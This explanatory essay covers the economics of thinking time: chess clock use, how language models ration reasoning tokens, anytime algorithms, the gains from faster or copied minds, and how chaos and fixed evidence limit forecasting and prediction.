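In 30-second games, thinking for an extra second raised the chance of winning by at most 2.8 percentage points through a better move and lowered it by 4.3 points through lost time. The imbalance was similar in one-minute games. Howard roughly estimates that players in the affected formats think about 40% too long. Among the weakest fifth of players in the fastest games, the loss was three to six times the gain. Howard found no clear departure from the best division of time among the strongest fifth, or among players with plenty of time left.

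Weaker players speed up when time is short, but not enough. Russek and colleagues calculated the best policy from measurements of how much losing clock time hurts a player, and similarly found that real players responded less to the time remaining than that policy would. When players in one-minute games have ten seconds left, Lichess reminds them by beeping and turning the clock red. Howard found that players then moved faster and made larger mistakes, by about a third of a pawn per move. Since they had been moving too slowly, the reminder probably helped, though it may have made some of them move too fast.

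Practice may explain why strong players judge their time better. In three-minute games, the top fifth of players played more than twice as many moves in a month as the bottom fifth. That fits the idea that good stopping rules come from long experience of similar decisions, but Howard could not separate practice from talent.

Some chess records also show worse play when players think longer, which looks like evidence against thinking. In three-minute games, each additional second spent on a move was associated with a result about 0.04 pawns worse. Zegners, Sunde and Strittmatter (2020), in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, studied more than 100,000 moves by professionals in slow tournament games and also found that faster moves were associated with better performance. They suggest that experts' intuition is often superior.

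But players think longest about the hardest positions, where they make more mistakes however long they think. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player finds the right move in 95% of easy positions after two seconds. In hard positions, she finds it 50% of the time after two seconds and 70% of the time after ten. If she thinks for two seconds in easy positions and ten in hard ones, her slow moves will be right less often than her quick ones, even though the extra eight seconds raise her accuracy in hard positions from 50% to 70%.

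Howard compared three-minute with five-minute games to separate the effect of time from that of difficulty, since the extra time under the longer limit doesn't depend on the position. In this comparison, an additional second improved a move by about 0.03 pawns.

A good stopping rule can create the same illusion among positions that look equally hard at the start. Players stop early when they soon see that one move is clearly best, and they keep thinking when the options stay close, which is when mistakes are most likely. Zegners and colleagues cite 2018 theoretical work by Drew Fudenberg and colleagues in which accuracy can fall with decision time even though the decision maker stops at the best moment.

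### How AI models ration thought

Some language models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is a form of test-time compute, the computation a model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Researchers measure the reasoning in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model produces one at a time, and a model can run out of tokens much as a chess player can run out of time.

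Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven models mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions. Each model saw every question and its point value at the start, had one token budget for the whole exam, and could work in any order. The table shows the average rank correlation between the tokens a model used on a question and three facts about that question. A value of 0 means no relationship, and a negative value in the last column means models used fewer tokens on later questions.

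| Questions in the exam | Points at stake | Difficulty | Position in the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.26 | −0.38 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.11 | −0.48 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in order until the budget ran out, and the points at stake made almost no difference. In 20-question exams, the five smaller models did substantial work on only 40% of the questions. In ten-question exams, about a third of all tokens went to questions that the same model failed even with a large budget for that question alone. When the hardest questions came first and carried the fewest points, the two strongest models, both versions of DeepSeek-V4, still worked largely in the order given and scored 16 to 19 points lower than when the easy questions came first.

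Dividing a budget among questions is the newspaper company's problem, so the exact solution can be hard to find, but much simpler rules would have improved the models' scores. All seven models scored lower on the 20-question exams, by 5 points on average, than when Fan and colleagues asked each question separately with an equal share of the budget. Asking separately also stops one question from interfering with another, which may account for part of the difference. When instructed to plan, the smaller models attempted 54% of the questions instead of 40%, but they gave no more weight to how many points each question was worth.

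The seven models included none of the leading closed ones, which may do better. If models learn mainly from one question at a time, they have little chance to learn that work on one question can take away from work on another.

Training can improve how a model decides how much to reason about a single question. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) based a training reward on the value of computation. The reward was the amount by which a chain of reasoning raised the model's log probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty for each token. The model wrote four chains for every training question. De Sabbata and colleagues kept those with above-average rewards, trained the model on them, and repeated the process five times.

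Compared with STaR, an earlier method that rewards only correct answers, the new method shortened the reasoning of two small Llama models by 23% and 32%. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 47.4% to 50.1% and from 61.9% to 63.5%. The models also learned to reason less on easier questions. The smaller one wrote about half as much on questions it could already answer without reasoning as on the others.

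Calculating the reward requires knowing the right answer, so a model could not do it while answering a new question. It does not need to, because training has already changed how much the model tends to write, much as Russell and Subramanian's designer chooses the mail sorter's program before any letters arrive.

In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a small model to begin each response with one token that selects minimal, short or long reasoning. During training, correct answers in the minimal and short modes received smaller rewards as they got longer, and any answer that exceeded its mode's length limit counted as wrong. After training, the model used 41% fewer tokens on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, while its accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. The model uses only one token to decide how long to think, but it decides before starting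 on the problem, so it cannot take account of how the work is going.

An earlier version of the method failed on a number puzzle whose instances were all about equally hard. The model came to use the same mode for every instance because they didn't differ enough in difficulty to favor different modes.

In both methods the researchers, not the model, decide how heavily to penalize each token. A model that has learned to be brief under one penalty will probably stay brief until it is retrained, even if tokens become much cheaper.

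## What changes when thinking becomes almost free

When a mind speeds up a thousandfold, each step of thinking delays its action by only a thousandth as much. If delay were all that mattered, the cost per step, c, would fall by the same factor. But each step also uses electricity and occupies hardware, however quickly it finishes, and the mind could have spent that step on another problem.

Suppose a simulation reduces utility by 0.001, of which 0.0009 comes from delay and 0.0001 from electricity use. If it runs a thousand times faster, the loss from delay almost disappears, but the loss from electricity use is still 0.0001. The total loss falls about tenfold, and a millionfold speedup would hardly reduce it further.

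Customers of AI companies already face a version of this trade. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of the company's strongest language models, customers can pay $80 per million output tokens instead of $40 for output up to 2.5 times as fast. Anthropic's *Fast mode*, the technical guide to the same option on related models, says the model and its capabilities are unchanged, so the extra $40 buys only speed. If the standard version writes 50 tokens a second (an invented figure), a million tokens take 5.6 hours, and fast mode saves up to 3.3 of them. It therefore lowers the full cost of thinking only if an hour's delay costs more than $12, and it raises the cost of a job that can run overnight.

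How much a mind loses by neglecting other problems depends on how many there are. Suppose it has 100 small decisions to make by tomorrow and time for 900 simulations, or nine per decision. A thousandfold speed-up allows 9,000 per decision, but if people respond by bringing it a thousand times as many decisions, it is back to nine. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (Zhang, 2026) discusses AI systems that start computing before the user finishes speaking, and points out that early work for one user can delay the answer to another.

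### The two-option example with cheaper simulations

In the choice between a safe 0.5 and an option that yields 1 at an unknown frequency, suppose the reasoner fixes the number of simulations, n, in advance. It expects 0.5 with no simulations and would expect 0.625 with an unlimited number, so thinking can add at most 0.125, however small c becomes.

For odd n, the uncertain option looks better than the safe one in exactly half of the equally likely results. In those cases its expected payment averages (3n + 5)/(4(n + 2)), and in the others the reasoner takes the safe 0.5. Averaging the two and subtracting from 0.625 leaves the part of the gain that the reasoner still misses:

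> unrealised gain = 1 / (8(n + 2))

An even number of simulations does no better than the odd number just below it, because the last simulation can at most tie the two options.

One more simulation reduces the unrealised gain by roughly 1/(8(n + 2)<sup>2</sup>) when n is large. Setting this equal to c gives a best n of about 1/√(8c) − 2.

| Cost per simulation | Best n | Gain before cost | Net gain |
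|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9 | 0.114 | 0.105 |
| 0.0001 | 33 | 0.121 | 0.118 |
| 0.000001 | about 350 | 0.125 | 0.124 |

A reasoner that computes a thousand times faster should do about forty times as many computations, and its net gain rises by about 19%. No speed-up could add much more, since the slow reasoner's net gain is already 0.105 out of a possible 0.125. The upper bound that Hay and colleagues proved for the average number of computations rises a thousandfold, from 250 to 250,000, so it is a poor guide to how much thinking is worthwhile here.

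### Anytime algorithms

Other problems may behave differently. Researchers compare problems by plotting decision quality against thinking time. The curve is easiest to draw for a procedure that always has some answer ready.

In the late 1980s Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy named such procedures anytime algorithms. An anytime algorithm can stop at any moment and return an answer, and the answer tends to improve the longer it runs. Protos, with its narrowing bounds, worked this way. Dean and Boddy's example was a robot courier, as Schut and Wooldridge (2001) recount in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*. The courier starts with some route through its delivery addresses and keeps looking for changes that shorten it, so it can set off at any time with the best route found so far. Zilberstein (1996), in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, surveys ways of controlling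 these algorithms in domains where computing the best possible answer is infeasible or not worth the computation.

An algorithm's performance profile is the curve of its expected answer quality against running time. Designers usually estimate it by running the algorithm on many sample problems. Horvitz and Breese's 1 − e<sup>−kt</sup> is one such profile, and the curve from the two-option example is another.

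Boddy and Dean's method for sharing time among several algorithms assumes that each algorithm's profile has diminishing returns. Schut and Wooldridge derive this from the assumption that answers never get worse with more time, but it doesn't follow, because a curve can rise slowly and then steeply without ever falling. It can even stay at zero until the algorithm finishes. *Any Time Probabilistic Reasoning for Sensor Validation* (2013) contrasts such a one-shot profile with an idealised exponential curve and a more realistic one.

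### Four shapes and a thousandfold speed-up

Horvitz and Breese's rule is to stop when the gain from another step has fallen to c. The rule works for every smooth profile with diminishing returns, but the profile's shape determines how long the reasoner thinks and how much a speed-up adds.

The first case is the exponential profile, where the unrealised gain shrinks by the same fraction with every step. The best stopping time, as before, is ln(k/c)/k. Cutting c to a thousandth of its value adds ln(1000)/k steps, or 69 steps if k is 0.1, however long the reasoner was thinking before. After those few dozen extra steps, the reasoner has gained nearly all it can from being a thousand times faster.

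With a power law, the unrealised gain shrinks much more slowly in the long run. If it is 1/(1 + bt)<sup>α</sup> after t steps, then:

> best stopping time = [(αb/c)<sup>1/(α+1)</sup> − 1] / b

The larger α is, the faster the approach to the limit. In the two-option example α is 1, so once the number of steps is large, a thousandfold fall in c multiplies the amount of thinking by roughly √1000, or about 32. If α is only 0.1, the same fall multiplies it by more than 500.

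Logarithmic growth has no limit. If the gain is a × ln(1 + t), another step adds a/(1 + t), and the reasoner should stop after a/c − 1 steps. A reasoner that is a thousand times faster should therefore take about a thousand times as many steps. If delay is the only drawback, it will think for about as long on an outside clock as the slower one did. Each thousandfold speed-up adds about a × ln(1000) to the gain.

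The threshold profile needs a different calculation because the steps before the solution add nothing on their own. If the solution is worth 1 and takes T steps, the reasoner should work until it reaches the solution when cT is less than 1, and otherwise not begin. A thousandfold speed-up adds almost nothing if cT was already far below 1, nearly the whole value of the solution if cT falls from above 1 to far below it, and nothing if cT stays above 1.

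In the numbers below, the cost per step is 0.001 for the slow mind and 0.000001 for the fast one. All the smooth curves start with the same slope.

| Gain after t steps | Steps, slow mind | Steps, fast mind | Net gain, slow mind | Net gain, fast mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential: 1 − e<sup>−0.1t</sup> | 46 | 115 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| Power law, α = 1: 1 − 1/(1 + 0.1t) | 90 | 3,152 | 0.810 | 0.994 |
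| Power law, α = 0.1: 1 − 1/(1 + t)<sup>0.1</sup> | 65 | 35,111 | 0.277 | 0.614 |
| Logarithmic: 0.1 × ln(1 + t) | 99 | 99,999 | 0.362 | 1.051 |
| Threshold: 1 once t reaches 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 0.995 |

The speed-up adds 6% to the net gain in the first row and nearly triples it in the fourth. In the last row, the slow mind doesn't think at all. Rational metareasoning gives the right stopping time in each case, but it doesn't determine which row a real problem belongs to. A prediction that extra thinking will soon stop being worthwhile therefore depends on assumptions about the problem and the algorithm.

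A faster mind can gain a lot even when the value of thinking has a limit. Under the slow power law, that value can never exceed 1, yet the fast mind more than doubles its net gain and still misses a third of what is available. A decision with a best possible outcome cannot follow a logarithm forever, but it might follow one over the whole range that any real mind could reach.

When returns are logarithmic, the gain from faster thinking depends on how steep the curve is. Some people have argued from logarithmic returns that faster machine minds would accomplish little. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) presents this argument as one of several positions in a debate about self-improving AI. According to the argument, most interesting tasks need exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in performance, so millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann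 would accomplish only logarithmically more than one. On the logarithmic curve in the table, a millionfold increase in the slow mind's thinking would add 1.38 to the 0.46 it had already gained before costs, though the same increase might add almost nothing on a flatter curve.

### Where the shapes come from

Sometimes the shape follows from the distribution of solution quality. *Optimally Stopped Optimization* (2016) compares running a randomised search algorithm to selling a house. Each run produces a solution of random quality, like an offer, and incurs a penalty for the computing time it uses. The searcher should accept the first solution above a threshold, set so that the expected improvement from one more run equals the penalty for that run. This threshold also equals the expected quality of the accepted solution minus the total penalty for all the runs.

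If solution quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the level is 1 − √(2c), where c is the cost of a run. Reducing c from 0.001 to 0.000001 raises the level from 0.955 to 0.999, an increase of less than 5%. If quality instead has no upper limit, but each extra unit makes solutions about 2.7 times rarer, the level is ln(1/c). With the same algorithm and stopping rule, the same reduction in c then doubles the level from 6.9 to 13.8.

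A smooth profile can also hide thresholds, because it averages over many problems. For example, a large collection might have as many problems that take between 100 and 1,000 steps to solve as between 1,000 and 10,000, and so on, with each problem worth nothing until solved. The number solved would then grow with the logarithm of thinking time, even though no single problem shows gradual improvement.

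If instead every unsolved problem has the same small chance of being solved at each step, the average profile is exponential. A reasoner that can tell when it has found the solution should continue until then, rather than use the exponential stopping time. With k at 0.1 and c at 0.001, stopping after 46 steps would sometimes mean giving up on a problem that is still as likely to be solved at the next step as it was at the first. Continuing until the solution appears reduces the gain by only 0.01 on average, leaving a net gain of 0.99 instead of 0.944.

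### Faster steps and more copies

The speed-up considered so far makes every step faster. A thousand copies of a mind, each working at the original speed, also perform a thousand times as many steps per second, and when the steps are independent they finish as quickly as a single mind running a thousand times faster. In the two-option example, each copy could run one simulation and the copies could pool the results.

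Extra copies of a mind are much less useful when one step needs the result of another, as in a long calculation. If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence and copies can share the rest perfectly, a thousand copies will finish in about a tenth of the time one would take, and adding more will barely help. A single mind running a thousand times faster would finish in a thousandth of the time. Zhang makes a similar point about AI systems that run several lines of reasoning at once. The delay before the answer depends on the longest chain of dependent steps, so adding up the time spent in parallel branches doesn't show how much sooner the answer will come.

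Copies can also do unnecessary work that a single mind would avoid. After one success, the best plan in the two-option example cost 0.0133 on average, because it usually skipped the second of its two simulations. Two copies that run the simulations at the same time can't use one result to decide whether the other is needed, so the total is 0.02 if the cost is electricity. If the cost is delay, running both at once may well be worth the extra work.

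Given enough memory, a mind a thousand times faster can do whatever a thousand copies could do by working through their tasks in turn, but the copies can't do everything the faster mind can. Serial speed is therefore more useful than extra copies for the same total number of steps per second. It may also be harder to achieve. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 can coordinate hundreds of subagents (AI workers that each handle part of a larger task), or even more than a thousand, whereas its fast mode reaches only 2.5 times the normal speed. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a larger serial gain, up to 14 times the standard speed for GPT-5.6 Sol on specialised hardware.

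### Deadlines

A fast mind gains most when a deadline would have cut a slow one short. Without a deadline, the slow mind stops when another step isn't worth taking, so if returns diminish, it skips only the least valuable steps. A deadline can stop it while each step is still worth a great deal. In the two-option example, a thousandfold speed-up would gain a reasoner with time for nine simulations about 10%, before subtracting anything for the computation used, and a reasoner with time for only one simulation 50%. If the deadline fell just before the first simulation finished, the slow reasoner would gain nothing from thinking and the fast one would gain almost the full 0.125.

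Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter shows the same effect. With random deadlines, its best single procedure scored 0.25. On a machine a thousand times faster, the most accurate procedure would take 7 milliseconds and score 0.70. Protos would no longer have to compromise in urgent cases either, since its 42 seconds of computing in the less urgent case would take about 42 milliseconds.

An agent that faces several deadlines must also decide what to think about first. Boddy and Dean's method works backwards from the last deadline. With two problems, it gives all the time between the first and second deadlines to the second problem, because nothing can improve the answer to the first once its deadline has passed. It then divides the time before the first deadline into slices and gives each slice to whichever problem will gain more from it.

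This method depends on diminishing returns. Without them, dividing the time can become as hard as it was for Conitzer and Sandholm's newspaper company, which needs delivery routes for three cities by 5 a.m. If the company's computer were a thousand times faster, it would do work that now takes 5,000 hours in the five hours available. It could then improve the routes in all three cities for as long as was useful, without having to work out how to divide the time.

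Faster thinking does not speed up the action that follows. *On Risk and Time Pressure* (2021) analyses an agent that must split its time before a deadline between thinking and doing. The best plan has at most three stages: doing, then thinking, then a final "Hail Mary" period of doing that lasts until the deadline. If the deadline is close enough, the agent skips the thinking. An agent that could think almost instantly would not have to skip it, and would have nearly all its time left for doing.

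A faster mind can also wait longer before it starts to think. In a hypothetical example from Zhang, four blocks of a sports report arrive one second apart. The user asks for a particular count only after four seconds and needs the answer half a second later. Counting and writing the answer take 1.25 seconds, so a system that waits for the question will be late. The system could instead prepare a general index while the report comes in, for a total of 3.25 seconds of work, or it could guess the question and risk being wrong.

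A processor 2.5 times faster would need neither, because it could wait for the question and still answer on time with the least work. But no processor, however fast, could count anything in a block that hadn't arrived yet.

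## The limit set by fixed evidence

Even a mind that could think instantly would have to act on the evidence it had. An ideal reasoner is an imagined agent in that position: it has drawn every conclusion its evidence supports, at no cost, and it chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Comparing a real mind with an ideal reasoner separates the loss from unfinished thinking from the loss from missing facts:

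> V<sub>full</sub> − V<sub>now</sub> = (V<sub>ideal</sub> − V<sub>now</sub>) + (V<sub>full</sub> − V<sub>ideal</sub>)

V<sub>now</sub> is the utility the mind can expect if it acts now. V<sub>ideal</sub> is what an ideal reasoner with the same evidence could expect, and V<sub>full</sub> is what an agent that knew every relevant fact could expect. The computation gap, V<sub>ideal</sub> − V<sub>now</sub>, is the mind's expected loss from not having finished thinking about the evidence it has. The information gap, V<sub>full</sub> − V<sub>ideal</sub>, is the ideal reasoner's expected loss from incomplete evidence.

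In the choice between a safe 0.5 and an option that pays 1 at an unknown frequency, the two gaps happen to be equal.

| What the reasoner knows | Expected payment |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the frequency | 0.5 |
| The frequency | 0.625 |
| What the option is about to pay | 0.75 |

The reasoner already has the simulator, so it can get as close as it likes to 0.625 by running enough simulations. Simulations cannot add the remaining 0.125, because in the model that Hay and colleagues use, they show only how often the uncertain option pays. If that frequency is 0.9, the ideal reasoner takes the uncertain option and gets 0.9 on average, while someone who knew the outcome in advance would average 0.95. If the frequency is 0.5, the ideal reasoner averages 0.5 and someone who knew the outcome would average 0.75.

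For the patient whose symptoms imply a 15% probability of respiratory failure, the computation gap closes as soon as the physician knows that the probability is below the threshold for ventilating. With the utilities used earlier, her expected utility is then 86.5 points. Knowing the patient's true condition would raise it to 95.5, so the information gap is 9 points.

### Why the total gain is bounded

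These examples follow from a general argument:

1. The mind's evidence does not change while it thinks.
2. Given that evidence, every available action has an expected utility, and the best achievable figure is finite.
3. However long the mind thinks, it ends by choosing one of those actions, so it cannot expect to do better than the best of them.
4. All its further thinking together can therefore add no more than the computation gap.

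Inventing a plan that nobody had considered closes part of the computation gap, but the third step still applies. The mind could have carried out that plan from the start if it had known how, so the ideal reasoner's figure already includes it.

The second step fails if payoffs have no limit. In a famous example, a game pays £2 if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, £4 if on the second, £8 if on the third and so on, so its expected payment is infinite. Nobody could pay such sums, so this seems a minor problem in practice. The first step is more likely to fail, because a mind with years to spare would probably look for new evidence.

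The limit holds on average, so a guess can beat the ideal reasoner on a particular occasion, but no reasoner can expect to be lucky. The limit also depends on the reasoner's initial beliefs, since two ideal reasoners who start with different beliefs can make the same observations and still disagree about which action is best.

Because the total gain is bounded, thinking cannot keep adding to it at a steady rate. If thinking can add at most 0.125, then at most twelve years of thought can each add 0.01. The bound doesn't determine which years those are, and on a problem with a threshold the whole gain might come in the millionth year.

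Knowing that a limit exists does not show how near it is. Chess players can see the whole board, so against a perfect opponent there are no hidden facts to learn, and any shortfall is a computation gap. Nobody can do better than win every game, but that limit does not help a program still far from perfect play decide when to stop thinking.

Estimates of what a body of evidence can support have been badly wrong. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take about 10<sup>30</sup> years of data. AI models trained on about 40 years of data now rival the best physics-based forecasts. The old estimate assumed that a forecaster would find a past day resembling today and expect the weather to develop in the same way, so it measured the limit of that method, and other methods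 could get much more from the same records.

### What processing can and cannot add

Information theory has a similar result, the data processing inequality. Let X be an unknown fact, Y some evidence about it, and Z anything computed from Y without further access to X. Then:

> I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Mutual information, written I, is the average amount, in bits, by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a scout reports which of two equally likely routes an enemy is guarding, and is right 80% of the time. The report provides about 0.28 bits of the one bit needed to settle the question, and no analysis of the report alone can raise that figure.

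*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains why thinking can produce new knowledge, although people sometimes conclude that it cannot. The game-playing program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength without studying any human games. It started from the rules and a learning procedure, both of which take little space to describe. By the standard measures of information, it learned almost nothing, because its skill follows from that short description. By the same measures, mathematicians learn nothing when they derive theorems from axioms.

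The standard measures give this odd answer because they are defined for an observer with unlimited computing power. An ideal reasoner would learn nothing from a proof, since it would already have drawn the conclusion. The inequality therefore limits how far thinking can close the information gap, but not the computation gap. It rules out learning how a coin landed just by thinking about it, but it doesn't rule out using facts already on record to work out how to play chess, cure a disease or build an engine.

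### A reserve placed by coin toss

An attacker must choose between a northern and a southern route. The defender tosses a fair coin to decide which route its one reserve force will guard, and hides the force well. The attacker wins if the chosen route is unguarded and loses otherwise.

The attacker could study the terrain and the defender's character for years and still win only half the time, because neither helps predict the coin. An attacker who chooses in a second does equally well. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the computation gap is 0 and the information gap is 0.5. A scout who is right 80% of the time raises the attacker's chance of winning to 80%.

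Thinking can help the attacker if the defender chooses without flipping a coin, because people who try to act randomly often alternate too much. Suppose this defender guards the same route twice in a row only 40% of the time, and the attacker has records of past battles. An attacker who finds the pattern will take the route the reserve guarded last time, and win 60% of the time.

| How the defender chooses | Attacker guesses | Attacker thinks without limit | Attacker has the scout |
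|---|---|---|---|
| By coin toss | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| With a habit of alternating | 50% | 60% | 80% |

Studying the records gains an attacker 10 percentage points, but only if the attacker has no scout. When the scout and the pattern in the records disagree, the scout is the better guide, so the pattern never changes the choice of an attacker who has one. New evidence can therefore make a long analysis of old evidence useless.

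The same attacker would do even better against a defender who used a weak random-number generator, because its output looks random only to an observer who cannot work out the rule behind it.

### Why better measurement adds so little foresight

No opponent hides next month's weather, but thinking may be almost as little help in predicting it. The atmosphere is chaotic, which means that two nearly identical states soon develop in very different ways. In the simplest kind of chaos, a small error δ<sub>0</sub> in the starting measurement grows exponentially at some rate λ, reaching δ<sub>0</sub>e<sup>λt</sup> after time t. A forecast is useful until the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate, Δ. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives the formula in Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*:

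> forecast range = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ<sub>0</sub>)

Measuring ten times more precisely adds ln(10)/λ to a forecast's range, however precise the measurement already was. If errors double every day, the gain is 3.3 days. At that rate, extending the forecast by ten days requires an initial error about a thousand times smaller, and thirty days requires one about a billion times smaller.

In Heninger's (2023) pinball example, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces it has grown about 240 million times, enough to turn the width of an atom into the width of a disk. AI Impacts, the research group that published the analysis, concludes that predicting more than 12 bounces is impossible in principle. A player who knew the position to a tenth of a millimetre could predict only three or four bounces.

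Thinking can still improve a chaotic forecast by improving the model behind it. *Non-Physical Intelligence Has A Ceiling*, a blog essay, estimates how much this could help for a double pendulum, which is one rod swinging from the end of another. The essay fitted the equations of motion to films of a real pendulum, then tested them on films not used in the fitting. Forecasts typically stayed close to the real pendulum for 0.91 seconds. The essay also ran the equations from pairs of starting states too similar for the camera to distinguish, and the two runs stayed close to each other for 1.40 seconds. On this estimate, a perfect model would add at most half a second to the 0.91, while a camera ten times more precise would add about a second to the 1.40.

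An ideal reasoner could probably exceed the 1.40-second limit. By combining many earlier frames with the equations of motion, it could locate the pendulum more precisely than the camera does in any one frame. More computation on existing measurements could therefore remove some of what looks like measurement error.

### How far ahead the weather is predictable

The logarithmic formula allows a forecast of any length if the initial error is small enough. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that some systems instead have a fixed limit on forecast range that no improvement in measurement can extend. The atmosphere contains swirls of many sizes, and errors grow faster in the smaller ones. An error confined to very small swirls quickly spreads to swirls twice as large, then more slowly to those twice as large again.

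*Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* adds up the times an error takes to spread from small swirls to larger ones. In a standard theory of turbulence, each step takes about 0.63 times as long as the next larger one. If the last and slowest step takes five days (an invented figure), the total is 5 + 3.1 + 2.0 + … days, which never exceeds about 13.5 however small the first error is. If the error starts ten steps down, halving the size of its swirls adds only about an hour.

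To test whether the real atmosphere behaves this way, Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, ran one of the best physics-based models repeatedly from starting states that differed by only a tenth of the uncertainty in current measurements. After 15 days the forecasts had little more in common than randomly chosen weather for the time of year. Zhang and colleagues put the useful range of current forecasts at about ten days, and estimated that a tenfold improvement in the starting measurements would add up to five more. Fuqing Zhang put the limit at "about two weeks", according to Penn State. Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the study's methods and experiments, according to *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020).

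Work with AI models has since produced a more direct challenge. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, started the AI model GraphCast from the standard record of the atmosphere and compared its forecast with the actual weather. They then adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this over longer and longer periods. Across 732 starting times in 2020, the adjustments reduced the error at ten days by an average of 86%. In a subset of 61 forecasts adjusted over 32 days, useful skill lasted 27.5 days. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state.

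No forecaster could have done this at the time, because choosing the adjustments required knowing the following weeks' weather. So the result doesn't show that more thought about today's observations would produce a 30-day forecast. If the result holds for the real atmosphere, it suggests that better observations could extend forecasts by more than Lorenz's argument allows.

The adjustments may partly have compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), they adjusted GraphCast's internal weights instead of the starting state, and the forecasts improved by a similar amount. We therefore cannot tell from a good fit to past weather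 whether the original error lay in the measurements or in the model. They then accepted changes to the starting state only if these helped both models, and the gap between the two models' improvements narrowed from 64% to 10%. This seems a promising way to find real errors in the measurements, though it too relies on hindsight.

AI weather models also lack the rapid early growth of tiny errors on which Lorenz's argument depends. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) tested four recent models on one five-day period and found that they struggled to reproduce this growth. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large weather systems in the real atmosphere too.

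Hassanzadeh and colleagues offer a different explanation: the training data leave out the small, fast movements. In a simplified mathematical model of the atmosphere, networks trained on complete data did show rapid error growth, and their large-scale forecasts were about seven times worse. The version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward 24 hours at a time made useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The one-hour version, whose training data included faster changes, did so for only 2.0 days, and its error growth was much closer to that of a physics-based model.

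So the lack of this growth in an AI model is weak evidence that the atmosphere lacks it too. But Vonich and Hakim's forecasts matched real weather, not just another run of GraphCast, so the two-week limit looks less secure than it did. A skilful 30-day forecast made without hindsight would put the limit in much more doubt.

### Does chaos limit any intelligence?

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use chaos to argue that intelligence has limits. They consider an agent whose computing power and memory are limited only by the laws of physics. Its measurements are still imprecise and its theories approximate, and quantum effects leave some uncertainty at the scale of atoms. In a chaotic system, these small uncertainties grow until reliable prediction is impossible. They argue that intelligence is much less useful in such systems because planning depends on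 prediction. They add that parts of the human brain can behave chaotically, which might make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate.

Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact course is not. For example, nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day next year, but we can estimate from past records roughly how often it rains there in that month. They also acknowledge that a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed.

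Their case about prediction is strong, but the step from prediction to usefulness is weaker. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies that the same argument would rule out successful human plans, yet people make them in the same chaotic world. Usefulness depends on the size of the computation gap, here how much predictable structure people have yet to find, which chaos theory doesn't determine.

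Commenters in the LessWrong discussion of Heninger and Johnson's essay point out that a good plan need not depend on unpredictable facts. People cope with weather they cannot forecast by preparing for whatever comes. The attacker facing the hidden reserve might likewise devise a third plan that wins 60% of the time wherever the reserve is. The attacker would still learn nothing about the coin by thinking, but would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 60%. If such a plan existed, the ideal reasoner's figure would have been 60% all along, and the earlier figure of 50% was correct only because the attacker had two options.

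Other commenters argue that chaotic systems are easy to steer because small pushes have large effects. An expert pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it instead of predicting a long series of bounces. This requires watching the ball, and one commenter notes that a controller who loses contact with a chaotic system also loses control of it. A mind with fixed information lacks this contact because it makes no new observations while it thinks.

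Some methods of control work without observation. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* describes a double pendulum held upright by rapid vibration. An engineer can design the vibration in advance and doesn't have to track the rods. Controlling an opponent this way is harder. Another commenter suggests that an opponent can base decisions on a source of randomness that outsiders cannot influence, as the defender does by tossing a coin.

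## How much unused information old evidence can hold

An ordinary reasoner may know far less than its evidence implies. For example, someone who intercepts an encrypted message may be unable to read any of it, even if the evidence they hold determines what it says. In RSA, a common encryption system, anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but decrypting it takes a private key. Suppose the public key consists of the numbers 33 and 3. To send the number 4, the sender calculates 4<sup>3</sup> = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. An eavesdropper who notices that 33 = 3 × 11 can use the two factors to calculate the private key, 7. They can then calculate 31<sup>7</sup> and divide by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the original message.

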